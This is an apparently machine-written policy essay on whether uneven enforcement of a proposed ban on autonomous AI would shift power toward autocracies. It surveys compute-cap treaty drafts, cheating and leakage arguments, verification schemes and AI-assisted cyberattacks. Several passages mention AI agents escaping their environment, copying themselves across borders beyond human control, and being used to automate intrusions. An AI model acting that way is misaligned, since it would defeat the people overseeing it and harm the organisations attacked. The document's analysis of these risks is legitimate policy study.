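# Would uneven domestic enforcement of an autonomous AI ban shift power toward autocracies?

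## What a ban on autonomous AI would forbid and who would enforce it

A ban on autonomous AI is a proposed legal limit on artificial intelligence that acts on its own, or on the training of systems capable enough to be dangerous if they did. No such ban is in force. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several versions since 2024, mainly because they fear that people could lose control of very capable systems. The drafts rely on each government to enforce the ban on its own firms and citizens, but governments differ greatly in how closely they can monitor their people. This raises the concern that autocracies might gain power if they enforced the ban strictly while people in democracies evaded it. Whether that would happen depends a good deal on what the ban forbids and whom it covers.

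### Autonomous AI and tool AI

Autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps and acts without a person approving each step. If someone asks it to arrange a family holiday for under $2,000, it compares flights, books a hotel, pays, and rebooks if the airline cancels. Tool AI answers or computes on request and leaves decisions and actions to people. A translation app, for example, translates the hotel's email into English, and the traveller decides what to reply.

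The line is blurrier than the examples suggest, because both kinds of product can use the same trained model. The holiday planner is autonomous largely because of the software around the model, which gives it access to a browser and a card number and keeps it working until the job is done. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants to keep the most powerful systems from being built, bases the distinction on human control. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Aguirre describes tools as systems in which people stay closely involved and delegate no key decisions. Aguirre would still let a tool have some autonomy if it came with guarantees limiting what it could do.

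### Two proposals

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They would do this mainly by capping the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). They would also limit how many AI chips anyone may hold without monitoring, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

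| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | Above 10²² FLOP, up to the relevant cap | Developer hands over code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Any training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
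| Holding AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Developers had already passed the proposed cap on training compute when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a margin for error, since nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

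The chip limit would make it impractical to train a model at the prohibited scale on a private cluster. An H100 running low-precision calculations at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen, the most a private cluster could contain, perform about 1.6×10¹⁶. At that rate, a training run reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster of this size would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and its owner could still train small models freely. Governments would have 120 days to locate and register every larger cluster, and would update the register every 90 days.

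Restrictions on research are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues call them "normally a bad idea". They include them because training methods keep improving: the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, in a little over four years a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²², which sixteen chips could perform in a week. A compute cap alone would therefore become less effective. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on spreading training across unmonitored sites. Each government would need an agency to keep track of researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise those who broke the rules.

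*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, has a similar aim but relies more on national regulators. Its first phase is meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Later phases would build international institutions and then a science of controllable AI. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists the plan's four safety conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. The blogger calls the self-improvement condition "extreme" and expects it to put policymakers off.

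Under ControlAI's plan, national regulators would license models above a certain size. They could halt a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. For the United States, ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) outline a commission whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms, split almost evenly between the two parties. A one-party state has no counterpart to such a commission, so even if Washington and Beijing signed identical terms, very different institutions would enforce them.

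### Why most proposals ban capability

Neither proposal bans autonomy itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft explicitly allows self-driving cars, and its technical body could authorise training above the cap for them. A model trained before the agreement could also keep doing autonomous tasks such as booking holidays. ControlAI's conditions come closer to regulating behaviour, but its licences also depend on the size of the model. Aguirre's example limits in *Keep The Future Human* are also limits on computation: 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times the institute's ceiling, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100s.

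Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. They propose limiting computation instead, because inspectors can count operations and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Whether the ban covers training or autonomous use matters a great deal for enforcement. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s; they are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To enforce a ban on autonomous use, the authorities would have to know what software was doing on millions of ordinary machines, and with whose permission. A training cap gives a democracy and an autocracy much the same job, supervising a limited number of large sites,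 while a ban on autonomous use favours whichever state already monitors its citizens' computers.

The enforcement gap, meaning the difference between two countries in how much banned private activity continues despite the law, should therefore be much narrower under a training cap. This is an inference from the design of the proposals, since nobody has tried either kind of ban. The inference is weaker if, before the ban takes effect, developers train a model that is dangerous merely to run, because the ban must then cover use as well as training, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In August 2025 they judged that it was not obvious that existing systems could speed up work on superintelligence by much. Models have improved considerably since then, so a ban adopted now might have to cover use from the start.

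### Three jobs that go by the name of enforcement

Arguments about who would cheat often treat three separate tasks as one. The first is domestic enforcement, which means making people and firms within a country obey. When it fails, the result is private leakage, such as a company training an oversized model in an unregistered data centre. The second is keeping the government itself within the rules. A government that runs a forbidden programme, or shields a favoured company that does, commits state defection. The third is verification, by which other states check that the agreement is holding, whether through inspections, intelligence or whistleblowers.

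The institute's draft binds governments on the first two counts by requiring each state to conduct no training above the caps and to permit none within its jurisdiction. Older treaties impose the same two duties. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a separate law in 1998 to apply its rules to American companies, because an agreement between governments does not by itself regulate chemical plants.

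A state that enforces the ban well against its citizens can still break it. Its police can keep citizens away from banned AI while its army builds some, and strict domestic enforcement would then make the army's monopoly more complete. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell weak policing from deliberate cheating. An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster has to work out whether the local police missed it or a ministry hid it, and Scher and colleagues warn that registering chips may not provide enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. Their draft agreement allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, to make the agreement easier to accept, but cheating by the state would be hardest to rule out at those sites.

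The worry about uneven domestic enforcement is that private actors will evade the ban more easily in some countries than in others. The danger that governments will break the ban themselves is separate, and we can learn little about it from evidence that autocracies control their citizens tightly.

### Which private actors

"Private actors" covers very different groups. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are few and conspicuous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress, so a regulator could identify most of them individually.

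Businesses that adopt AI are far more numerous, but a training cap would barely affect them. They could keep using existing models in monitored data centres, and a firm with its own modest cluster might have to move the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. But a ban on autonomous use would make these businesses the main enforcement problem. A company that suspects its competitors of letting AI agents handle their purchasing has a strong reason to do the same and keep quiet about it.

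Individuals with suitable hardware can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using those models, and aim only to prevent large modifications, but even that would be hard to enforce. By their figures, sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to reach the 10²³ FLOP cap on further training. Continuing past the first week without approval would be illegal, but no inspector would be monitoring the hardware.

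Some of these breaches matter far more than others. A frontier developer that defies the cap may produce a system more capable than any rival's, while a hobbyist who keeps an old model running adds almost nothing to national strength. A single serious breach could therefore change a country's position more than thousands of minor ones.

### Relative power and the two-country shorthand

Relative power is one state's military, economic and technological strength compared with a rival's. Two countries can both forgo large benefits under a ban without changing the balance between them. But a ban can also shift that balance even if it is perfectly enforced. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The ban itself would cause that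 loss, however well both sides enforced it. Isolating the effect of uneven enforcement therefore requires a comparison with the same ban evenly enforced, because a comparison with no ban would count the lost lead as an effect of uneven enforcement.

In most of this debate, the United States stands for "democracies" and China for "autocracies". This shorthand is practical because most frontier development happens in those two countries, and the institute's draft gives each a veto. But it leaves out democracies with unusual leverage over the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The shorthand also makes China look typical of autocracies, most of which have no frontier developers to police. With only one country on each side, it is also hard to tell whether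 a difference in enforcement comes from the type of regime or from other factors, such as the size of the AI industry or access to chips.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either proposal would require. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safety rules, but they differed on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to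 Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific commitment concerns the armed forces. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). This limits autonomy itself, which the ban proposals mostly avoid doing, and it applies to governments, not private actors. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment will work.

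Competition continues alongside the talks. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In the same remarks carried by AsiaOne, Bessent called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

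## Two opposite arguments that uneven enforcement favours autocracies

Critics of an agreement often predict that it would strengthen autocracies, but they start from opposite views of how democracies behave. Some argue that democracies would enforce the ban too weakly against their own citizens (the leakage argument). Others argue that democracies would obey the ban while autocracies broke it in secret (the cheating argument).

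### The leakage argument

1. Autocracies already monitor their citizens and companies closely, and can punish them with little interference from courts or the press.
2. Courts, privacy law and constitutional rights stop democracies from doing the same.
3. People and firms in democracies would therefore keep more banned AI running than people and firms in autocracies.
4. Banned AI in private hands does a country more harm than good, for example through crime, accidents or a loss of government authority.
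5. Conclusion: the ban would weaken democracies relative to autocracies.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If illegal AI made a country richer or better defended, the same enforcement gap would favour democracies.

The full argument is hard to find in print and is mostly inferred from writing about surveillance and state power. The closest published version is Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), which contrasts the West with China, whose regulators had just drafted rules requiring user verification and security reviews for chatbots. Hammond thinks Western democracies are unlikely to adopt such strict controls and might not be able to enforce them. Because AI spreads faster through the private sector than through government, Hammond expects liberal governments to grow weaker relative to their own societies. Hammond stops short of concluding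 that autocracies would gain relative power, and the argument does not show that they would, because a country can grow stronger relative to its rivals even as its government grows weaker relative to its citizens.

Hammond also points out that liberal societies leave much of their surveillance to private organisations, such as employers and data brokers, which can do things that a constitution forbids the state to do. This weakens the second premise, because a democracy might enforce part of a ban through the companies that rent out computing power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) later described two dangers for free societies, a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to control everyone and an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to private actors with powerful AI. The leakage argument assumes that democracies would lose authority in this way while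 autocracies benefited from using AI for control.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that safety might require mass surveillance. He imagines a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a single person could kill billions. Every state would then have to watch its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who tried. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. Bostrom does not claim that autocracies would gain. The leakage argument works only if most of the harm stays in the country that leaks, and a pandemic that began in a lax democracy would kill people in strict autocracies too.

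Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* gives more practical support for the premise about democracies. It responded to the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and argued that no American agency had clear authority to order such a halt. The paper also argued that opponents would immediately challenge a halt in court, and that companies might have a First Amendment right to train models on lawfully obtained data. The government would not raid offices as it did during Prohibition, so it would probably have to ask companies to certify their own compliance, and it would rarely catch violations without a whistleblower. This argument assumes that nobody tracks computing power. The chip registers and on-site inspectors that Scher and colleagues propose would make a large training run much harder to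 hide.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) rejects the argument that authoritarian states, with extensive surveillance and few judges or journalists to restrain them, could control autonomous AI where democracies cannot. Veitch thinks they would also fail, because AI agents can move across borders and copy themselves, and no police force can frighten or imprison them. These are good reasons to doubt that a state could discipline agents that had already escaped human control. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could enforce a ban on building or running such agents, because the police could still arrest the people responsible and seize their chips.

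### The cheating argument

1. Democracies enforce treaties through domestic law, so their governments and companies would obey the ban.
2. The leaders of an autocracy stand above the law, and would let their own programmes continue.
3. Other states could not reliably detect the cheating, or would not punish it.
4. Conclusion: the ban would hold democracies back and leave autocracies free to advance.

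Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument confidently and in detail in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect Americans to obey any regulations "more or less", because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries. They argue that in China, the Communist Party would make sure that nobody had to comply.

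Their first piece of evidence is trade, where they say China gained access to foreign markets whose courts enforce the rules, but used its national power to keep the same rules from being enforced at home. They also think China has a strong motive to cheat on an AI agreement. It is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most AI products run, and in the hardware needed to run them, so it would gain if it sped up while everyone else slowed down.

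Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because AI is so general. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change an inspector could see. They also doubt that democracies would act on evidence of cheating, and cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent instead of negotiating. Based on outside estimates, they think the West's control of critical technology could remain effective for five to ten years.

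Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, yet their policy requires governments to track chips closely enough to keep them out of China. The tasks differ, since governments can enforce export controls at factories in friendly countries, while verification requires access inside China. But a government that could trace chips from the factory would have a fair idea of how many a rival owned, which is much of what an inspector needs to know.

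Their examples of weak export controls are also hard to reconcile with the premise that democracies obey. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. At least eleven Chinese organisations tried to use restricted American chips through cloud services. Customers in China kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI banned the region. Not all of this was illegal, but it shows how easily private buyers and sellers get around American restrictions, so it comes closer to supporting the leakage argument.

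McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, similarly conclude that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They add that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which governments and companies are unlikely to grant. But they also argue that nations in general cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened. If so, the United States would be tempted to cheat too. The cheating argument then needs a further reason why democracies would resist, such as a free press that makes programmes harder to keep secret.

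### How both could be true

Brookings expected Americans to get around a moratorium easily, while Dodge and Hochberg expect them to obey a treaty. These predictions seem to contradict each other, but both can be right if they apply to different groups of Americans.

| Who might break the ban | In a democracy | In an autocracy | Argument that relies on this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms and individuals | Many carry on illegally | Police stop most of them | Leakage |
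| Large developers | Obey the law | Obey unless officials protect them | Cheating |
| The government | Keeps to the treaty | Runs a secret programme | Cheating |

A large American developer would probably comply with a ban because it has lawyers, shareholders and data centres that it cannot hide, but a small firm running a forbidden agent on its own machines might not. In China, the police might shut down a small firm while a ministry protected a large developer.

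Bostrom makes much the same distinction between policing inside states and cooperation between them. He also suggests that strong domestic control may have made past wars worse by helping states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

People who combine the two arguments tend to count evidence for one as evidence for the other. But surveillance of citizens is evidence only about private leakage, and past treaty violations are evidence only about state defection. Pooling the evidence implausibly suggests that an autocracy controls its citizens perfectly while its army does as it likes, and that a democracy is both lawless and obedient. It also makes the claim that autocracies gain an advantage very hard to disprove, since either weak or strong American enforcement would confirm it.

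The two effects may partly cancel out. Suppose a Chinese ministry runs a secret programme while American companies quietly keep using banned agents. If the agents make those companies more productive, this leakage narrows the gap opened by China's cheating. Leakage adds to the damage from cheating only if the leaked AI harms the country where it is used. Stricter policing of American companies would reduce leakage but leave the United States further behind if China cheated.

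### Two objections to the leakage argument

Even if democracies did have more leakage, stricter enforcement might slow innovation in autocracies. Surveillance aimed at forbidden AI could make engineers and investors wary of permitted AI too, and some of them might leave the country. This objection holds only if enforcing the ban reduces an autocracy's useful innovation more than its existing controls already do, and if that extra loss is greater than the harm leakage does to a democracy. Evidence that autocracies innovate less in general would not be enough, because that would be true without a ban. The extra loss would probably be small under a training cap, which would barely affect most programmers.

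The other main objection is that private leakage matters less than state programmes. Its supporters would have to show that large, organised programmes produce most of the military and economic advantage from advanced AI, and that small private users can neither match that advantage nor do serious damage.

Ruling out serious damage would be harder. Bostrom points out that a state can tolerate a few offenders when harm builds up slowly, as with carbon emissions, but not when one offender can cause a catastrophe. This objection would not reassure democracies even if it succeeded, because the importance of state programmes is what makes the cheating argument worrying.

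### The reply that a pause would be mutual

Supporters of a pause complain that almost nobody has proposed the unilateral pause their critics attack. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a deal with China and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says China must sign the treaty, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, who wants enough major powers to join that no country puts itself at a disadvantage.

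This answers the charge that the United States would stop alone, but not the cheating argument, which concerns what happens after both sides have signed. Alexander concedes that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly defect.

A fuller answer is to design a deal that would hold even if both sides tried to cheat. The best-developed example is Plan A, described in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through electricity use and sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The project estimates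 that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

If those figures are roughly right, verification is more feasible than Dodge and Hochberg think. Inspectors would monitor chips and training runs, so they would not have to work out whether a model was writing legal briefs or phishing emails. Both sides agree that China has reason to sign because it is behind. Dodge and Hochberg think this gives China a motive to sign and then cheat, whereas Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing.

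China may not stay behind for long. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. Chinese negotiators would also have doubts about American compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which both governments would like to stop, but each worries that the other will keep racing.

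The economist Li Gan (2026) models how long such a deal could last in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starting with a follower six months behind the leader. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as each side has less time to respond, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

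In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan assumes the costs and benefits to each country, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that a cheating follower races at full speed, whereas the secret programme in Plan A has only a small share of the country's chips. Still, Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than the agreement survives in any of these examples.

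In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests a partial remedy for this problem. Data centres built after the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed, so that neither side could restart the race with far more computing power. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results.

Kokotajlo also now thinks that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This complicates the reply that a pause would be mutual, because American companies would face limits before Chinese companies did. Gan's model partly supports Kokotajlo's reasoning. In it, a follower cut off from new American ideas slows down but still catches up within a year. Kokotajlo's team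 gives Plan A or something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own agreement does not yet exist.

More efficient training would eventually undermine any deal based on counting chips. Alexander accepts that once a cluster small enough for a university laboratory can train dangerous AI, a deal without trust becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few such machines. Stopping technology from reaching that point might require what Alexander calls "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The difference between regimes that the leakage argument describes would matter most then, because governments would have to police large numbers of small private users.

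## When illegal AI use strengthens or weakens the country it happens in

People usually break a ban on AI because the AI is useful to them. A wholesaler who keeps an illegal agent running to handle overnight orders adds to the country's output. A fraudster who uses one to talk to a thousand victims at once does damage, though the victims may be in another country. The leakage argument holds only if illegal AI does more harm than useful work and enough of that harm falls within the country.

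### A two-country model

A small model shows how these conditions interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not estimate anything.

A democracy has L_D units of private leakage and an autocracy has L_A. Each unit brings a benefit b to the country where it happens and also causes harm h, with both measured on one scale of national strength. A share s of the harm falls on the rival, and the rest stays at home. The democracy collects the benefit of its own leakage, bears the harm that stays at home, and bears whatever harm arrives from the autocracy. Its strength changes by:

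L_D × (b − (1 − s)h) − L_A × s × h

The autocracy's strength changes by the mirror image:

L_A × (b − (1 − s)h) − L_D × s × h

Subtracting the autocracy's change from the democracy's gives the shift in relative power:

(L_D − L_A) × (b − (1 − 2s)h)

The share s counts double in the balance because the leaking country escapes the harm that crosses the border, and its rival suffers it.

If both countries enforce the ban equally well, L_D equals L_A and leakage doesn't change the balance of power, however much there is. If the democracy leaks more, the autocracy gains only when (1 − 2s)h is larger than b. That cannot happen if illegal AI does more good than harm, or if at least half of the harm falls on the rival.

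Suppose the democracy has 10 units of leakage and the autocracy has 2, and each unit brings a benefit of 1 and a harm of 3.

| Share of harm that falls on the rival | Change in the democracy | Change in the autocracy | Democracy minus autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −15.2 | −8.8 | −6.4 |
| 0.4 | −10.4 | −13.6 | +3.2 |

Illegal AI does three times as much harm as good in both rows, and the two countries together lose 24. But the democracy falls behind the autocracy in one row and pulls ahead in the other. With these numbers, the result reverses when a third of the harm crosses the border. So evidence that illegal AI is harmful overall, even very harmful, does not establish that the autocracy would gain.

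### What autonomous agents add to output

A ban on autonomous AI would leave tool AI legal, so the benefit b includes only the extra work that agents do beyond those tools. This makes b smaller than the total value of AI.

Most of the well-known productivity studies are therefore of little use for estimating b. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews them, including one that found a 14 to 15 percent gain among customer-support staff and another in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster. They all tested tools that complete text or answer questions, and both countries could keep those gains under the ban. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested coding agents on benchmarks with no people involved. This makes it hard to tell what the agents add to a working team.

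The most useful comparison is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete made 40 percent more commits, which are saved batches of changes to a program. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that finish an assigned task alone brought it to 180 percent.

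How much of this would be illegal depends on how the law treated agents that work alongside a developer, some of which need approval for each step. If the law banned only agents that work alone, a developer who used them anyway would go from 2.4 times the original number of commits to 2.8 times, a gain of one sixth. If it banned both types, the same developer would go from 1.4 times to 2.8 times, doubling their commits.

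The gains are much smaller by the time software reaches users. Autocomplete raised the number of releases (finished versions of a program) by 10 percent, and all the tools together raised it by 30 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for agents of both types. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

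Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. An agent can write code very quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. At that elasticity, in a hypothetical stage of production where code and human review carry equal weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent if the amount of review stayed the same.

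These figures probably understate what agents can do now. The data end in the first half of 2026, models have improved since, and an agent good enough to review its own work would remove part of the bottleneck. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use. But AI is most advanced in software, so agents may add less in other fields. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of thirteen AI models or with none. AI raised their earnings by 83 cents a minute on ordinary tasks but by only 18 cents on agentic tasks, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

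Defence against hackers is another benefit, and a ban could put it at risk. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If law-abiding defenders gave up autonomous agents while criminals kept them, each criminal would do more damage, so the size of h depends partly on the ban itself.

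### Whether illegal use would spread through the economy

A gain for individual programmers matters to national power only if it adds up across the economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the most developed case that it can. He argues that in great-power competition, being first to use a general-purpose technology throughout the economy matters more than inventing it, because the growth comes from thousands of ordinary firms using it. Historians of that competition, by contrast, tend to focus on which country invented leading technologies such as the steam engine or electrical equipment. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) warned that judging a country by its innovation alone is misleading when it is much better at inventing than adopting.

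If Ding is right, widespread leakage could help a democracy. A country whose small firms quietly used agents for accounting, design and purchasing would adopt the technology more broadly than a rival whose firms obeyed the law. The theory fits this kind of leakage much better than one secret training run, which would give only one company a capable model.

But illegality would slow the spread of AI agents. A firm that hides its agents cannot advertise for staff who know how to run them, sue a supplier whose agent fails, or explain at a trade conference what worked. Ding's mechanism depends on ordinary firms learning to use a technology, and much of that learning happens in the open. Illegal use would therefore benefit a country more where the authorities tolerated it than where firms had to hide it, even if the same number of firms took part.

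The theory also bears on what an autocracy would give up by enforcing a ban strictly. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in manufacturing, health care and government than about building human-level AI. A cap on training would leave most of that programme alone, but a ban on autonomous use would cut into it because factory robots and software agents are among the products China most wants to spread.

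Whether the United States or China is ahead in AI adoption depends on the measure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. China still had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is larger. A McKinsey survey from earlier that year found that AI use was almost equally widespread in North America and Greater China. None of these figures separates agents from chatbots, so they cannot show which economy would lose more from a ban on autonomous use.

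Ding told the senators that the theory concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI affects national security. A country could win the economic contest Ding describes and still lose a war, or suffer an attack that wiped out several years of growth.

### How much harm illegal AI does

Criminals already use autonomous AI. In late 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for security teams to test their own defences, especially a program called Artex, with either cheap open-weight models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper.

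The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes largely automated campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October. ("Super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI, under a naming rule from the Trump administration.) The AI agents move from scouting a network to stealing its data, change failed requests within moments, and try passwords as they find them. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that America's civilian cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies.

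These warnings show that h is well above zero, but they do not put a figure on it because they describe attacks without estimating the losses. The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so organisations with good basic security could have avoided much of the damage. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

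Governments are also responsible for a large part of the most serious harm. Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that it believed states were linked to around 75 percent of them (summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). A ban on private use would not stop those attacks, and they do not belong in h. That leaves roughly 50 of that year's incidents, some of which may have had nothing to do with AI.

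A training cap would do little about the rest in the short run, because criminals could keep using existing open-weight models. The NCSC's description suggests these are good enough for the job.

### How much of the harm crosses borders

Harms from illegal AI use vary in how far they spread beyond the country where it happens. An agent that ruins its owner's accounts hurts one domestic firm. Fraud in Mandarin or Dutch mostly hurts speakers of that language. The loss of government authority that Hammond fears also stays at home, since the police who lose control are local. Computer intrusions are much less tied to place, and an engineered pandemic, the sort of danger that worries Bostrom, could reach everyone.

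Recent evidence on cyberattacks points to a lot of cross-border harm. British and American authorities warned about the same program within weeks of each other, and press reports link it to a breach at the European Commission. The FBI says the campaigns hit organisations "globally". But nobody has published a figure that could serve as s. The FBI has not said who the attackers are, and the internet addresses it lists do not reveal where an attacker lives, because they may belong to rented cloud machines.

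Leakage can be hard to assign to one country. Chan warns that a sophisticated attacker could split a job between American and Chinese AI providers so that neither sees enough to become suspicious. An attacker in a third country could do the same. Better policing in the United States would stop only part of this activity, leaving Americans exposed to the rest.

Two features of cross-border harm would change the model's answer, and they push in opposite directions.

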